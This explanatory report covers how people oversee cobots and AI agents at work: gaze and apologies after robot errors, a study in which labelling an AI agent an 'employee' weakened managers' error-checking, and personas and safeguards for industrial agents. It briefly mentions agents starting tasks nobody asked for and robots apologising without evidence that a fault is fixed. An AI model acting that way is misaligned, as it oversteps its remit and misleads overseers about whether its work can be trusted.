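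People's gaze moved between areas more often during failures, partly because each failure made the robot's turn at least 15 seconds longer, which left more time for glances. The share of time they spent looking at each area is not inflated by longer turns. When the robot froze, people looked at its body for a larger share of the time than in a normal turn. When it put a piece in the wrong place, the shares did not differ significantly from normal. A wrong placement, the kind of error an inspector has to catch, may therefore not attract attention by itself the way a stalled arm does.

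Participants did not become more watchful as the failures added up, either. In the first puzzle, 47% of the time they spent looking at the puzzle was on the spot where the robot's piece belonged. By the fourth, this had fallen to 22%. Everyone did the puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles' shapes may account for some of the decline.

The apology had no clear effect on where people looked. Those who heard it gave slightly higher ratings of trust and intelligence, but they also felt more anxious (p = .027). Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that some people who heard no apology did not realise the robot had made a mistake, because it corrected itself within seconds. If so, the anxiety was useful, because it came from learning about an error that people would otherwise have missed. The evidence is weak because the first 13 participants heard the apologies and the last 14 did not, so any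 other change between the two groups could have caused the difference.

### When an apology covers a continuing fault

Most researchers who study trust repair look for the words that restore the most trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment in which apologies, explanations and promises restored belief in a robot's ability about equally well, and all of them did better than denials. This is a poor result for safety, because an operator can learn from an accurate explanation whether the fault is likely to return, but a promise to do better is a recording that the robot can play whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

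The wording of the apology raises a similar problem. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites research in which a machine that had failed through lack of competence regained more trust by taking the blame than by blaming something else. This may be reasonable among people, because someone who accepts responsibility is more likely to change. But if a cobot says "my camera misread the colour", the operator has a reason to check the colour of the next box, whereas "somebody loaded the wrong bricks" would, if true, be a reason to keep trusting the camera. A designer who chose the apology that scored best on a trust questionnaire could therefore restore the most trust when the operator has the most reason to be cautious.

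An apology restores warranted trust when it comes with evidence that the fault is gone. After a colour error, for example, the cobot could photograph a test card, confirm that it reads the colours correctly, and list the boxes it inspected since its last successful test. The operator would then know whether to trust its reading of the next box and which earlier boxes to recheck. Naderi and colleagues recommend pairing any apology with a correction or a means of verification, and suggest that after two failures a robot should show its work or ask a person to confirm it.

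A second error soon after the first makes a lasting fault much more likely. If a reflection caused the first wrong brick and the cobot now gets one box in 200 wrong, the chance of another error in the next ten boxes is about 5%. If the camera has slipped and the cobot gets one box in ten wrong, the chance is 65%. Suppose that after the first error the operator put the chance of a slipped camera at 12%, where forgiving the error and checking the camera are equally good choices. A second error within ten boxes should raise that estimate to about 64%, and another apology from the cobot should not lower it.

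## Does calling an AI agent an employee weaken the review of its work?

People are more likely to find and fix a machine's faults if they feel responsible for its work. Some companies now introduce AI agents as employees, with a name, a job title and a manager. The manager may then treat a mistake in the agent's work as the agent's responsibility.

### Agents on the organisation chart

In 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would train and manage AI "employees" like people, then dropped part of the plan after a backlash (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). The idea still spread, and according to UNLEASH's *BCG, MIT* (2025), 76% of executives in a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) saw AI agents as co-workers rather than tools.

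In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or on a chart of who does which task.

Wiles and colleagues describe a fictional agent called Heath Ledger that handles a finance department's invoices. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, drafts a short approval memo and chases missing paperwork, but cannot release a payment until a manager signs off. The same software could be presented as an unnamed tool and do the same work. Either way, the manager's approval is the last safeguard, and it offers little protection if the manager has not read the memo carefully.

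McBride (2026) argues in *Humans and AI Agents* for putting agents on the organization chart, partly because companies are unsure where AI fits into their work. Kropp, Bedard, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues add that leaders hope this will make the technology feel less foreign to staff or show investors that they are ambitious.

### Five documents and three supposed authors

In January 2026, Wiles, of Boston University, and three researchers from BCG tested whether calling an AI agent an employee weakens managers' review of its work. About a week after a survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, which were job descriptions for HR managers and budgets for finance managers.

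Everyone received the same documents with one of three introductions. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third read the same about Alex, a human employee and recent hire.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall by dividing twice their product by their sum. If a document has 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, the manager scores 0.47, which is close to the average in the experiment.

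Managers then decided whether to ask for a second reviewer. Almost everyone said yes when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers repeated the question with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leaders and the AI system.

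### No average effect, but a large one in some firms

Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score was almost identical with either AI label, and the margin of error was only about four points, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The results changed when the researchers separated out managers whose firms already listed agents on their organization charts. Each table cell gives the average with the tool label, followed by the estimated change with the AI-employee label.

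| | All managers | No agents on charts | Agents on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 (−0.004) | 0.49 (+0.015) | 0.44 (−0.069) |
| Recall | 41% (−0.4 points) | 42% (+1.5) | 37% (−7.1) |
| Precision | 70% (−2.6) | 71% (−1.2) | 70% (−7.7) |
| Requested a second review with tickets at stake | 46% (+2.6) | 45% (−3.1) | 50% (+22.1) |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% (−1.7) | 62% (+0.5) | 51% (−9.3) |
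| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% (+3.2) | 12% (+1.7) | 19% (+8.4) |

In firms that list AI agents on their organization charts, managers found fewer of ALEX-3's errors when it was called an employee. They also asked for a second review more often and took less responsibility. The label made little difference in the other firms.

These figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026, but later accounts agree with them. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version with much the same result. AIオジイLab.'s *「AI社員」って何さ。給料も払ってないのに* (2026), a Japanese blog post from December based on a news report about the study, also gives no large overall difference and a 22-point rise in requests for review among firms with agents on their organization charts. By then the researchers were calling the pattern the "hot potato effect".

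### Why the summaries give 16%, 17% or 18%

The draft and HCAMag's account both give a 16% fall in the F1 score, which is the drop of 0.069 divided by the score of 0.44 with the tool label. AIオジイLab. gives 17%. That figure could come from dividing 0.084, the difference in the label's effect between the two kinds of firm, by 0.49, the score in firms without agents on their organization charts, or the researchers may have revised their estimates.

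BCG says managers caught 18% fewer errors in both *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), which summarise articles by members of the team. No F1 figure in the March draft gives 18%. Catching fewer errors strictly means lower recall, which fell by 19% in the draft (7.1 points out of 37), so the 18% may be a recall figure from a slightly different analysis.

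These differences are minor. More seriously, neither BCG summary says that the 18% applies only to managers whose firms list agents on their charts. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) and Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* also present the results as if they applied to managers in general. Most managers surveyed worked at firms with no agents on their charts, where the experiment found no sign that the label weakened review.

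Some accounts also confuse the experiment with the survey. Rogelberg reports that participants who read about an AI employee worried 7% more about being replaced. In the March draft, the label had no significant effect on job insecurity in the experiment. In the survey, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate did worry more about their jobs, but that is a correlation, and those leaders may also have been planning more automation.

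### Who answers for the mistake?

Wiles and colleagues think that calling an AI agent an employee changes whose work a document seems to be. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool expects to answer for it, much as they would for a spreadsheet. Wiles told HCAMag that someone who started calling the spreadsheet Steve might come to believe that a mistake in it was Steve's. People at some companies already talk this way. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a manager whose company has an agent named Kevin recalls people asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

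Managers also answer for their human staff, which gives them a reason to check the staff's work. Human employees can share the responsibility because an employer can retrain, discipline or dismiss them, but none of these measures works on Kevin. Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, in which managers feel the AI is responsible although only people can face the consequences. One manager they interviewed said the company would not give the AI a poor performance review, but that a mistake was "on the technology" and not on the human.

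Greater trust does not seem to explain the weaker review. Managers at firms with agents on their organization charts were no more confident signing off ALEX-3's documents than the tool's, and they asked for more second reviews. Wiles suggests in *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) that managers saw the errors as a problem for the technical team or for the executives who had wanted AI employees.

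The evidence that managers checked less carefully because they felt less responsible is weaker than the evidence that they checked less carefully. Managers assigned responsibility after the review, so those who knew they had done badly may have shifted the blame. The difference between the two kinds of firm in how much responsibility managers took was also not quite significant (p about .06). A direct test would be to tell half of ALEX-3's managers that they would personally answer for any error they missed. If the explanation is right, those managers should check as carefully as people who think they used a tool.

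*AI-Induced Human Responsibility* seems to suggest the opposite, since it found that people felt more responsible for a moral failure when their partner was an AI system than when it was a person. Both results can be true because the comparisons differ. In the document experiment, managers on average took about as much responsibility for ALEX-3's work as for human Alex's. The drop in responsibility appeared in the comparison with a tool, and only in firms with agents on their organization charts.

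Feeling responsible is also different from having control. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workplaces where an AI system makes some or all of the decisions but workers still answer for the outcomes. A manager in that position could feel less responsible for an agent's mistake and still lose their job over it. Calling everything a tool doesn't remove the problem either, according to *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026), because an agent, unlike an ordinary tool, can start tasks that nobody asked it to do.

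### What the human employee rules out

Managers did not give human Alex's documents the same weak review as ALEX-3's, which suggests that they don't simply check less whenever somebody else has written the draft. Among managers at firms with agents on their organization charts, the F1 score was about five points higher for Alex than for the tool, and requests for a second review were about 14 points lower. Both differences are uncertain because the groups were small, but neither resembles the pattern for ALEX-3.

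Wiles and colleagues also present an analysis with human Alex as the baseline. It is the same statistical model rearranged, so it is not a separate confirmation.

The introductions also differed in other ways. ALEX-3 had been in the team for six months, while managers had only recently started using the tool, and people may check a new tool more closely. Familiarity alone would not explain why the label mattered only in some firms, but it could have contributed to the effect in those firms. The introduction also gave ALEX-3 a name, a reporting line and a place on the chart all at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

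ALEX-3 was not especially humanlike either. It had a serial number, no face and no voice, and the text plainly described it as a generative AI system. A name alone had little effect on trust in a robot arm once people had worked with it, so ALEX-3's role in the organisation is a more likely cause than its name.

### How firm is the result?

The draft does not report how many of the 813 managers worked at firms with agents on their organization charts. If the share was the same as in the survey, there were about 190, or roughly 60 for each label. The draft's graphs show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. At the 90% level, its standard errors imply a fall in the F1 score of about one to 13 points, or 2% to 29% of the original score. A 95% interval would reach roughly zero.

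The rise in requests for review is better supported, with a 90% interval of roughly 9 to 35 points. The difference between the two kinds of firm has a p-value of about .004 for requests and .03 for the F1 score.

Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by daily AI use, firm size and whether they worked in technology, and they present these splits as checks on the main one. But if any of the four splits could have been reported as the main result, the chance of at least one reaching p = .03 by luck is about 11%, compared with less than 2% for p = .004.

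This concern would be smaller if the researchers had planned the split in advance. The public part of the registration (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) doesn't mention organisation charts, and the analysis plan is not public, so it is unclear whether they did. But they asked about the charts before the experiment, so the labels could not have influenced the answers. They also had a theory of why the charts should matter, which is that a manager who has never seen an AI employee may not take ALEX-3 seriously.

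Managers were also not randomly assigned to firms with agents on their charts. Those firms were larger, and 43% of their participants were in the most junior of three management ranks, compared with 30% at other firms. These firms were more likely to encourage AI use, but also twice as likely to discourage it (18% compared with 9%). The checks make it unlikely that size, industry or heavy AI use explains the result, but the draft reports no such check for rank.

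The experiment randomly assigned the label each manager saw within these firms, so it is reasonable evidence that the label changed their behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the charts made managers susceptible to the label. Adding an agent to a company's chart may not weaken review, and removing one may not improve it.

Managers' own reports would have been a poor warning of weaker review. In the survey, 66% of managers at firms with agents on their org charts said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other firms.

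### Does the label at least help acceptance?

The AI-employee label raised the share of managers who were comfortable managing an AI employee from 58% to 69%. It did not make them more willing to adopt AI, but about 89% were already willing, so there was little room for an increase. An experiment with reluctant staff would be a fairer test of that effect. The label also did not measurably weaken most managers' checking of the work in this experiment.

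Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers want companies to expect a change in behaviour and manage it. They are not telling companies to keep agents off their org charts or to stop naming them.

### Can a second reviewer make up the difference?

Passing work to a colleague can be the right decision. Among managers at firms with agents on their organization charts, the employee label raised the share who made the right decision about a second review, given how many errors they had caught, from about 51% to 68%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that they knew how badly they had done. Even with the tool label, managers at these firms caught an average of 37% of the errors, so most had probably caught fewer than half, and requesting second reviews more often for any reason would have produced more right decisions.

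Whether the extra reviews make up for weaker checking depends on the second reviewer. This example uses invented recall figures with a similar percentage fall. A document has 20 errors. With the tool label, the manager finds 50% of them and asks for a second review half the time. With the AI-employee label, the manager finds 42% and asks 72% of the time.

| Errors missed, on average | AI tool | AI employee |
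|---|---|---|
| After the manager's review | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| If a second reviewer catches half of what reaches them | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| If a second reviewer catches a fifth | 9.0 | 9.9 |

A second reviewer needs to catch about 48% of the remaining errors to make up for the manager's weaker check. At that rate, the same number of errors gets through under either label.

With the experiment's recall figures (37% falling to 30%), the break-even point is about 37%. That is close to what the participants achieved, but a second reviewer would have a harder job because the manager has already removed the most obvious errors. The second reviewer may also search less carefully, as people tend to do when someone else has already checked.

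The example assumes that managers are equally likely to ask for help whether they missed many errors or few. If they ask mainly when they have missed many, second reviews will catch more errors. Even if the number of missed errors stays the same, the company pays for 22 more reviews per hundred documents. A manager who sees only the final error count would not notice that the AI employee had created extra work for someone else.

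### From offices to plants

The result applies most directly to paperwork. An AI agent in a plant might draft the steps for isolating a press before maintenance, and a supervisor might have a few minutes between other jobs to approve them. Leaving a valve off that list is much like leaving a line out of a budget, but a worker could lose a hand as a result. If the supervisor thinks of the list as the agent's work, they may read it less carefully, for the same reason the managers did.

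Even then, the label may not be the plant's biggest problem, because managers in the experiment missed well over half of the errors whatever they believed about the author. The time limit probably explains much of this, but supervisors are often short of time too.

Correctly checking an AI's answer against the manual may not be enough either. Heil (2026), in a commentary also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, points out that a reviewer can confirm that the answer matches its source without knowing whether anyone keeps the source up to date. A supervisor could therefore approve a torque setting that matches the manual but is wrong because the plant switched to a different bolt last year.

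The result applies less well to somebody watching a cobot or inspecting parts, because the managers could reread a sentence, while an operator may have only a second to notice a crooked part. The documents also contained many errors, so the experiment cannot show whether the label matters more or less after a long run without mistakes.

Responsibility may also work differently in industrial settings. All the managers surveyed worked in HR or finance, and only 11% were in the manufacturing or construction industries. The most they could lose in the experiment was three tickets. An operator who could be injured by a bad instruction has a strong reason to check it, whoever wrote it. But the person who approves an instruction is often not the one who reaches into the machine, and a supervisor in an office may feel no more at risk than the managers did.

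The extra second reviews are the part least likely to carry over to a factory. A finance manager can send a doubtful budget to a colleague and wait until the next day, but a night-shift technician with a stopped line and nobody senior on site may have no one to ask. Without them, the AI-employee label in the example would leave 11.6 errors instead of 10.

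## What persona, if any, should an AI agent in a safety-critical workplace have?

An AI agent that drafts safety instructions has to present itself somehow, even if only through a product name and a text box. Most of the agents and assistants that plants had begun to use by 2026 are named for their function, but the people who sell or run them often compare them to an experienced colleague.

### Agents in control rooms and nuclear plants

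In a chemical plant's control room, operators watch hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flows and step in when one drifts. Honeywell (2026), which makes control systems for these plants, announced Experion Cognition, an addition with AI agents, and demonstrated it at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to the company, in several pilots the platform predicted trouble an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm.

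Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes three of the agents. One looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted while still giving plausible readings, another uses machine learning to find unusual patterns, and a third follows fixed rules. A small language model turns the plant's written procedures into automated instructions, and the plant's experts verify the instructions before operators can use them.

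It is less clear how much the operator approves at the time. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), a Honeywell designer says operators can pause the system, review its proposals and decide whether to let it act. The designer's example is replacing a faulty sensor's reading with a calculated value, but the preview gives the same replacement as an example of automatic action. If the system does act automatically, the only human check beforehand is the experts' approval of the instruction, perhaps months earlier.

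Honeywell's agents have plain names, such as "sensor malfunction agent", but when promoting the system, its managers have compared it to a veteran with 30 years' experience. In Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025), one of them described an earlier version as "like having an additional person sitting beside you". That version had a chat panel and could reply aloud.

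This comparison could discourage the people who most need to check the system from doing so. A new operator is unlikely to overrule a 30-year veteran, and Honeywell is selling the system partly to plants whose veterans are retiring. Nobody has tested whether the comparison has this effect.

Honeywell also expects the system to let each operator take on more responsibilities, and people check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. At the preview, Honeywell's Colin Hams had the audience count basketball passes, and people missed a gorilla in plain view. Hams used this to explain why operators need help during a plant disturbance, when they can follow only three to five items. But the same limit applies when they have to check an agent's proposal during the disturbance.

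Nuclear plants have begun with a more limited assistant. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the startup Atomic Canyon has made NIVA, short for Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, available to commercial reactors across North America. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* also describes the two assistants that make up NIVA. One answers questions about regulations and technical guidance, and the other finds reports of relevant events at other plants. Neither operates equipment, and each answer contains citations that staff can check.

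A third assistant would help with troubleshooting, which is closer to hands-on work with the equipment. It would suggest possible causes of a fault and take operators through complex questions step by step. Engineers could check each suggestion against plant records before they touched anything. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists an oversight committee of utilities and industry bodies. The slides also include a warning that every screenshot shows unverified output, which is a useful cue.

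At Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors in the southern United States, employees have built their own agents with Microsoft Copilot. Burkett (2025), in *AI at work*, describes one called Safety Advisor Copilot, which work planners can use to make sure a maintenance job's paperwork includes the right safety information. Its developer says it puts a subject matter expert's knowledge "by your side". If the agent leaves out a hazard and the planner doesn't notice, the technician may not know about it.

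These accounts come from the organisations that make or use the systems, or from trade reports based on their statements. None gives an error rate or counts the errors that users missed.

### Humanoid robots on the factory floor

Humanoid robots resemble people partly because human-sized arms and hands suit workstations built for people. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) counts more than five million industrial robots, but humanoids are still rare among them. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026 but that most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms. That may change, as GXO and Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid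 robots* (2026).

BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) reports that in one of the longer trials, at the company's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid robot called Figure 02 placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW calls the robot reliable but does not say how many parts it misplaced, and even an error rate of one in 1,000 would have meant about 90 misplaced parts.

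BMW introduces AEON, the humanoid it is testing in Leipzig, as a new colleague. AEON has a humanlike torso on wheels, weighs 60 kilograms and moves at up to 2.5 metres per second. That is ten times the speed of the cobot gripper in the earlier examples, so AEON could travel 1.25 metres while a worker looked away for half a second.

BMW says workers' curiosity about Figure 02 soon turned into acceptance. It also says it explained the project's goals to workers early and chose a part of the plant where they were used to new technology, so the robot's humanlike form may have contributed little to their acceptance. The trial also led BMW to add barriers and partitions, which protect people regardless of how much they trust the robot.

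Figure 03, the next model, can hold spoken conversations, according to BMW Group (2026). Its job in Spartanburg is to sort parts into a trolley in the order assembly workers will need them. Speech could help a worker report a wrong part, but a fluent conversation could also persuade the worker that the parts must be in the right order.

A humanoid robot's body can itself hurt people. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from research papers, industry reports and online videos. The most common of the twelve types was a robot falling onto a person (18 events), followed by blows from an arm or torso (15). These counts are not accident rates, partly because people are more likely to post videos of robots falling over than of robots working normally.

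In about 73% of cases, at least two warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a sudden twist of the torso, overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, which gives a bystander very little time to react. Workers might also stand too close because they expect a humanoid to catch itself as a person would. Wen notes that existing safety methods mostly assume that stopping a robot ends the danger, but that a robot that has to balance may fall when it stops.

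### Four ways to present the same agent

The choice of persona is easier to study in an agent that exists only as software, because its designers can change the persona without changing anything else. One such agent could draft isolation plans. Before anyone reaches into a machine, workers have to shut off and lock every source of energy that could move it, heat it or put it under pressure. The agent would read the plant's drawings and list the valves and breakers to lock, and a person would then approve the list. ConocoPhillips's isolation standard for its Alaskan sites, for example, requires the shift supervisor, or someone the supervisor designates, to approve every isolation.

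The employer could present this agent in four ways:

- A plain tool called "isolation planner" produces the list and nothing else.
- A tool with functional cues also shows which drawing each step comes from and marks the steps where the records disagree.
- A named assistant, "Nora", produces the plain list in a friendly conversation.
- A named colleague, also "Nora", has the title of isolation planner, a place in the maintenance team and a supervisor.

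In the table, "direct" means an experiment measured the effect while people reviewed documents they believed an AI system had drafted. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from another task or machine, and "conjecture" means no experiment has measured the effect. The direct evidence comes from offices, because nobody has run such an experiment with isolation plans.

| | Trust | Attention | Error detection |
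|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool | Depends mainly on experience with it (analogy) | Drops when other work competes (analogy) | Managers found 41% of planted errors (direct) |
| Tool with functional cues | Little change at first, but a sharp fall after a wrong cue (analogy) | Shifts to the marked steps (analogy) | Better for marked errors (analogy), perhaps worse for unmarked ones (conjecture) |
| Named assistant | Little change from the name, perhaps some rise from a voice or warm manner (analogy) | Little change (conjecture) | Little change, unless a warm manner makes the model less accurate (analogy) |
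| Named colleague | No clear change (direct) | Less careful reading if the supervisor feels less responsible (conjecture) | No change on average, but fewer errors found where firms list agents on their organisation charts (direct) |

The tool with functional cues is the best default because it is the only one of the four options with evidence of better error detection. In the earlier experiments, an informative voice helped people reject wrong advice about ships, and expressions of doubt helped them reject wrong answers to medical questions. The named assistant seems fairly harmless if its manner doesn't affect the model's accuracy. The named colleague has a plausible disadvantage and no demonstrated safety benefit.

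In *Designing Intent*, Chiossi, Rasch and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose the cues, although they did not test it. They distinguish what a machine perceives, how it reasons and what it expects to happen next. For the isolation planner, those would be the drawing it read, its reason for choosing a particular valve, and the pressure the gauge should show once the valve is shut. They also warn that showing too much of this information can overload people. A supervisor with only a few minutes may need just the drawing number and the expected pressure, with the reasoning available in one click.

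Omissions are the most dangerous errors and the hardest to mark. If the agent leaves out a valve, the draft has no line where it could attach a warning or a citation. A supervisor could find every citation in the plan correct and still approve a plan that leaves a pipe under pressure.

A better cue for this kind of error is a list of every energy source on the drawings, with the step that isolates each one. Suppose a press has an electrical supply, a hydraulic line, compressed air, and a heavy ram that could fall. If the plan isolates only the first three, the supervisor sees an empty space beside the ram and doesn't have to remember it. The list will omit any source missing from the drawings, so somebody still has to look at the press.

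### What a persona can offer

Some operators ignore good advice. A persona might help, because a friendly assistant with a name may be harder to dismiss. If the control-room agents do give five to ten minutes' warning, an operator who dismisses it loses time they could use to prevent an accident.

A record of past warnings could be a safer way to build operators' trust than a humanlike persona. If the screen shows that 36 of the agent's last 40 warnings came before a real fault, a sceptical operator has a reason to take the next one seriously, but if only eight did, the operator has a reason to check first. The record raises trust in a reliable agent and lowers it in an unreliable one, while a name or a friendly manner would affect trust in both in much the same way.

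A persona can also make communication faster. People whose hands are busy need a way to address a voice assistant, and operators in a plant with several agents need to tell them apart. Functional names serve both purposes. In one example that Control Global reports, an engineer starts a request with "Hey, Cognition", which is the product's name. "Sensor malfunction agent" is clumsier to say than "Nora", but a new operator can tell from it what the agent is for.

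Most of the remaining gain in speed comes from letting engineers ask NIVA questions in plain language instead of searching through thousands of pages. This would work equally well if the assistant had no name.

Functional cues are less likely to replace a persona's social benefits. An apprentice who is embarrassed to ask the supervisor what a symbol on a drawing means might ask a patient, friendly assistant, so a persona could prevent errors that no warning label would. This is conjecture, but it is the best safety argument for a persona. An employer could test it by giving new staff an assistant either with or without a persona, then comparing how many questions they ask and how many mistakes they make.

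Acceptance is a weaker argument for giving an agent a persona. Managers who read about an AI employee became more comfortable with the idea of managing one, but operators may have other reasons to resist an agent, such as fear for their jobs. BMW's early explanation of its goals addressed such fears more directly than a name could.

An employer who still wants a persona can keep most of its benefits by giving the agent a product name and a friendly but brief manner. The employer can leave out the job title, the reporting line and any comparison with a veteran worker, since these imply either that somebody else is responsible for the work or that the agent has a competence nobody has measured.

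### One name for several levels of reliability

People expect a colleague's abilities to stay roughly the same from week to week, but an agent's software can change overnight while its name stays the same. Honeywell, for example, has separated its platform's AI from the control system so that plants can add AI capabilities without disturbing the controls. This is sensible engineering, but it means an operator's experience with last month's agent may not apply to this month's.

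AI models can differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured this in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Each model guessed on some share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, from 4% to 59%, and gave no answer to the rest.

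The table shows how this could affect an agent that answers 100 questions about a plant, assuming that every model can answer 90 of them correctly.

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong answers | Questions left unanswered | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 0.4 | 9.6 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 1.1 | 8.9 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 94.7% |
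| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 5.9 | 4.1 | 93.8% |

If an employer replaced the first model with the last and kept the name Nora, operators would receive almost 15 times as many wrong answers from what seemed to be the same assistant. They might think it had improved, because it would answer more questions.

The gap in a plant could be smaller or larger, because the models differ in how many questions they can answer correctly and the firm tested them at different effort settings. The test also measures general knowledge, while a plant's agent would usually look up answers in documents. Still, the example suggests that the choice of model can matter far more than the employee label, which raised the number of missed errors by about a ninth even in the firms where it had an effect.

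Reliability can also vary within one product. Honeywell's platform combines a rule-based agent with one that uses machine learning. The first should behave predictably in situations its rules cover. The second may find faults nobody wrote a rule for, but it may also raise more false alarms. If a single companion delivered both kinds of advice in the same voice, operators would find it harder to trust one and doubt the other.

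Giving each function its own name would help, as would a label showing the model's version and the date it last changed. After each change, the employer should test the agent on a fixed set of past isolation jobs with known answers and tell operators how its errors have changed. Otherwise operators have to learn the new error rate from their own mistakes.

### Safeguards

The most valuable check on an isolation plan is done at the machine. US safety rules already require a worker to verify that the energy is off before starting work, for instance by trying to start the machine or reading a pressure gauge. If the agent forgot a valve and the supervisor overlooked it, the gauge may show that there is still pressure. This check may miss the problem if the pipe has no gauge or pressure builds up again later, so the checks on paper still matter.

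The plan should name the person who approved it and should not give the agent a name that could be mistaken for a person's. EU-OSHA cites research in which people held robots more accountable for mistakes than they held other objects, so an agent with a human name could easily share the blame. The supervisor who approves the plan also needs time to read it and the authority to refuse it, because without these a signature only gives the employer someone to blame.

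Expecting feedback kept people from loafing in the earlier monitoring experiment. But supervisors may get little feedback, because most missed errors in isolation plans are discovered only if somebody at the machine notices them.

A second check is most useful when the second person works independently. Under Chevron's (2026) rules for work at its retail sites, the person who verifies a safety check should not be the worker who carried it out. For isolation plans, the second person could list the press's energy sources before seeing the agent's draft.

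Shared information can undermine this check even when the people are independent. Suppose the agent omits a valve in one plan in 100, and a second person finds 80% of such omissions. One plan in 500 then goes out with a valve missing. But if half of the omissions come from an outdated drawing that the second person also uses, that person misses all of those and finds 80% of the rest, so one plan in 167 goes out with a valve missing. The second person should therefore trace the pipes on the floor as well as on paper.

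The same problem arises when one AI agent checks another. Slides on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, list self-checks, peer checks, independent verification and management review as human methods that also work for AI. Two agents built on the same model and reading the same drawings provide only weak independent verification, because they are likely to make many of the same errors.

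Planted errors can measure how well supervisors check isolation plans, as long as nobody can act on a faulty one. The software could announce the planted error as soon as the supervisor presses "approve", before it releases the plan or anyone collects a lock. A supervisor who finds 40 of 50 planted errors in a year could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. That estimate is precise enough to identify a serious problem, but not to rank supervisors or detect a small decline.

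Displaying the agent's confidence helps only if the figures are accurate, which the employer can check on the old isolation jobs. If the agent marks 100 steps as 95% certain, about five should be wrong. If 20 are wrong, the display makes overtrust worse, and the employer should remove it until the figures are accurate. Even an accurate percentage covers only the steps in the plan, not any that it omits, so it needs to appear beside the list of energy sources.

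Some researchers hope to detect misplaced trust by watching the operator. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tracked people's movements while a robot arm helped them pour chemicals. The measures included how much people faced the robot's gripper and how quickly they reacted to it. After seeing the arm move in a new way, participants chose whether the new movement or their previous favourite better promoted trust. A machine-learning model predicted these choices with 84% accuracy.

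This shows which movements people prefer, which helps make them comfortable, but it doesn't show whether the arm deserves their trust. A system that adjusted the arm to maximise trust would raise trust equally well in an arm that spills the chemicals. The model also used measures of the arm's motion, so some of its accuracy may have come from data about the robot rather than the person.

Monitoring would produce many false alarms even if it did measure overtrust. Suppose five of 100 operators overtrust a machine, and the system correctly classifies 84% of those who overtrust it and 84% of those who don't. It would flag about four of the five but also about 15 of the other 95, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be wrong. EU-OSHA says that constant monitoring can also cause stress and reduce workers' trust in their employer, and that workers should know what data a robot collects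 about them. Planted errors are less intrusive and directly measure whether operators catch the machine's mistakes.

### What the rules require

No rule described here forbids giving an industrial AI agent a name or a face. The most specific advice comes from EU-OSHA's 2022 policy brief, which recommends giving a robot eyes or ears only if it can process what those organs would perceive. By the same reasoning, a plant should not give an agent a conversational voice unless the agent can understand speech over the plant's noise. The brief is not binding, and it states that its contents reflect its authors' views, not necessarily the agency's. It recommends training people about automation bias but notes that researchers had not yet developed concrete ways to prevent that bias.

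The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Employers who use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A persona that encouraged supervisors to approve plans without reading them would fit badly with both duties, but the Act does not limit how many errors an overseer may miss.

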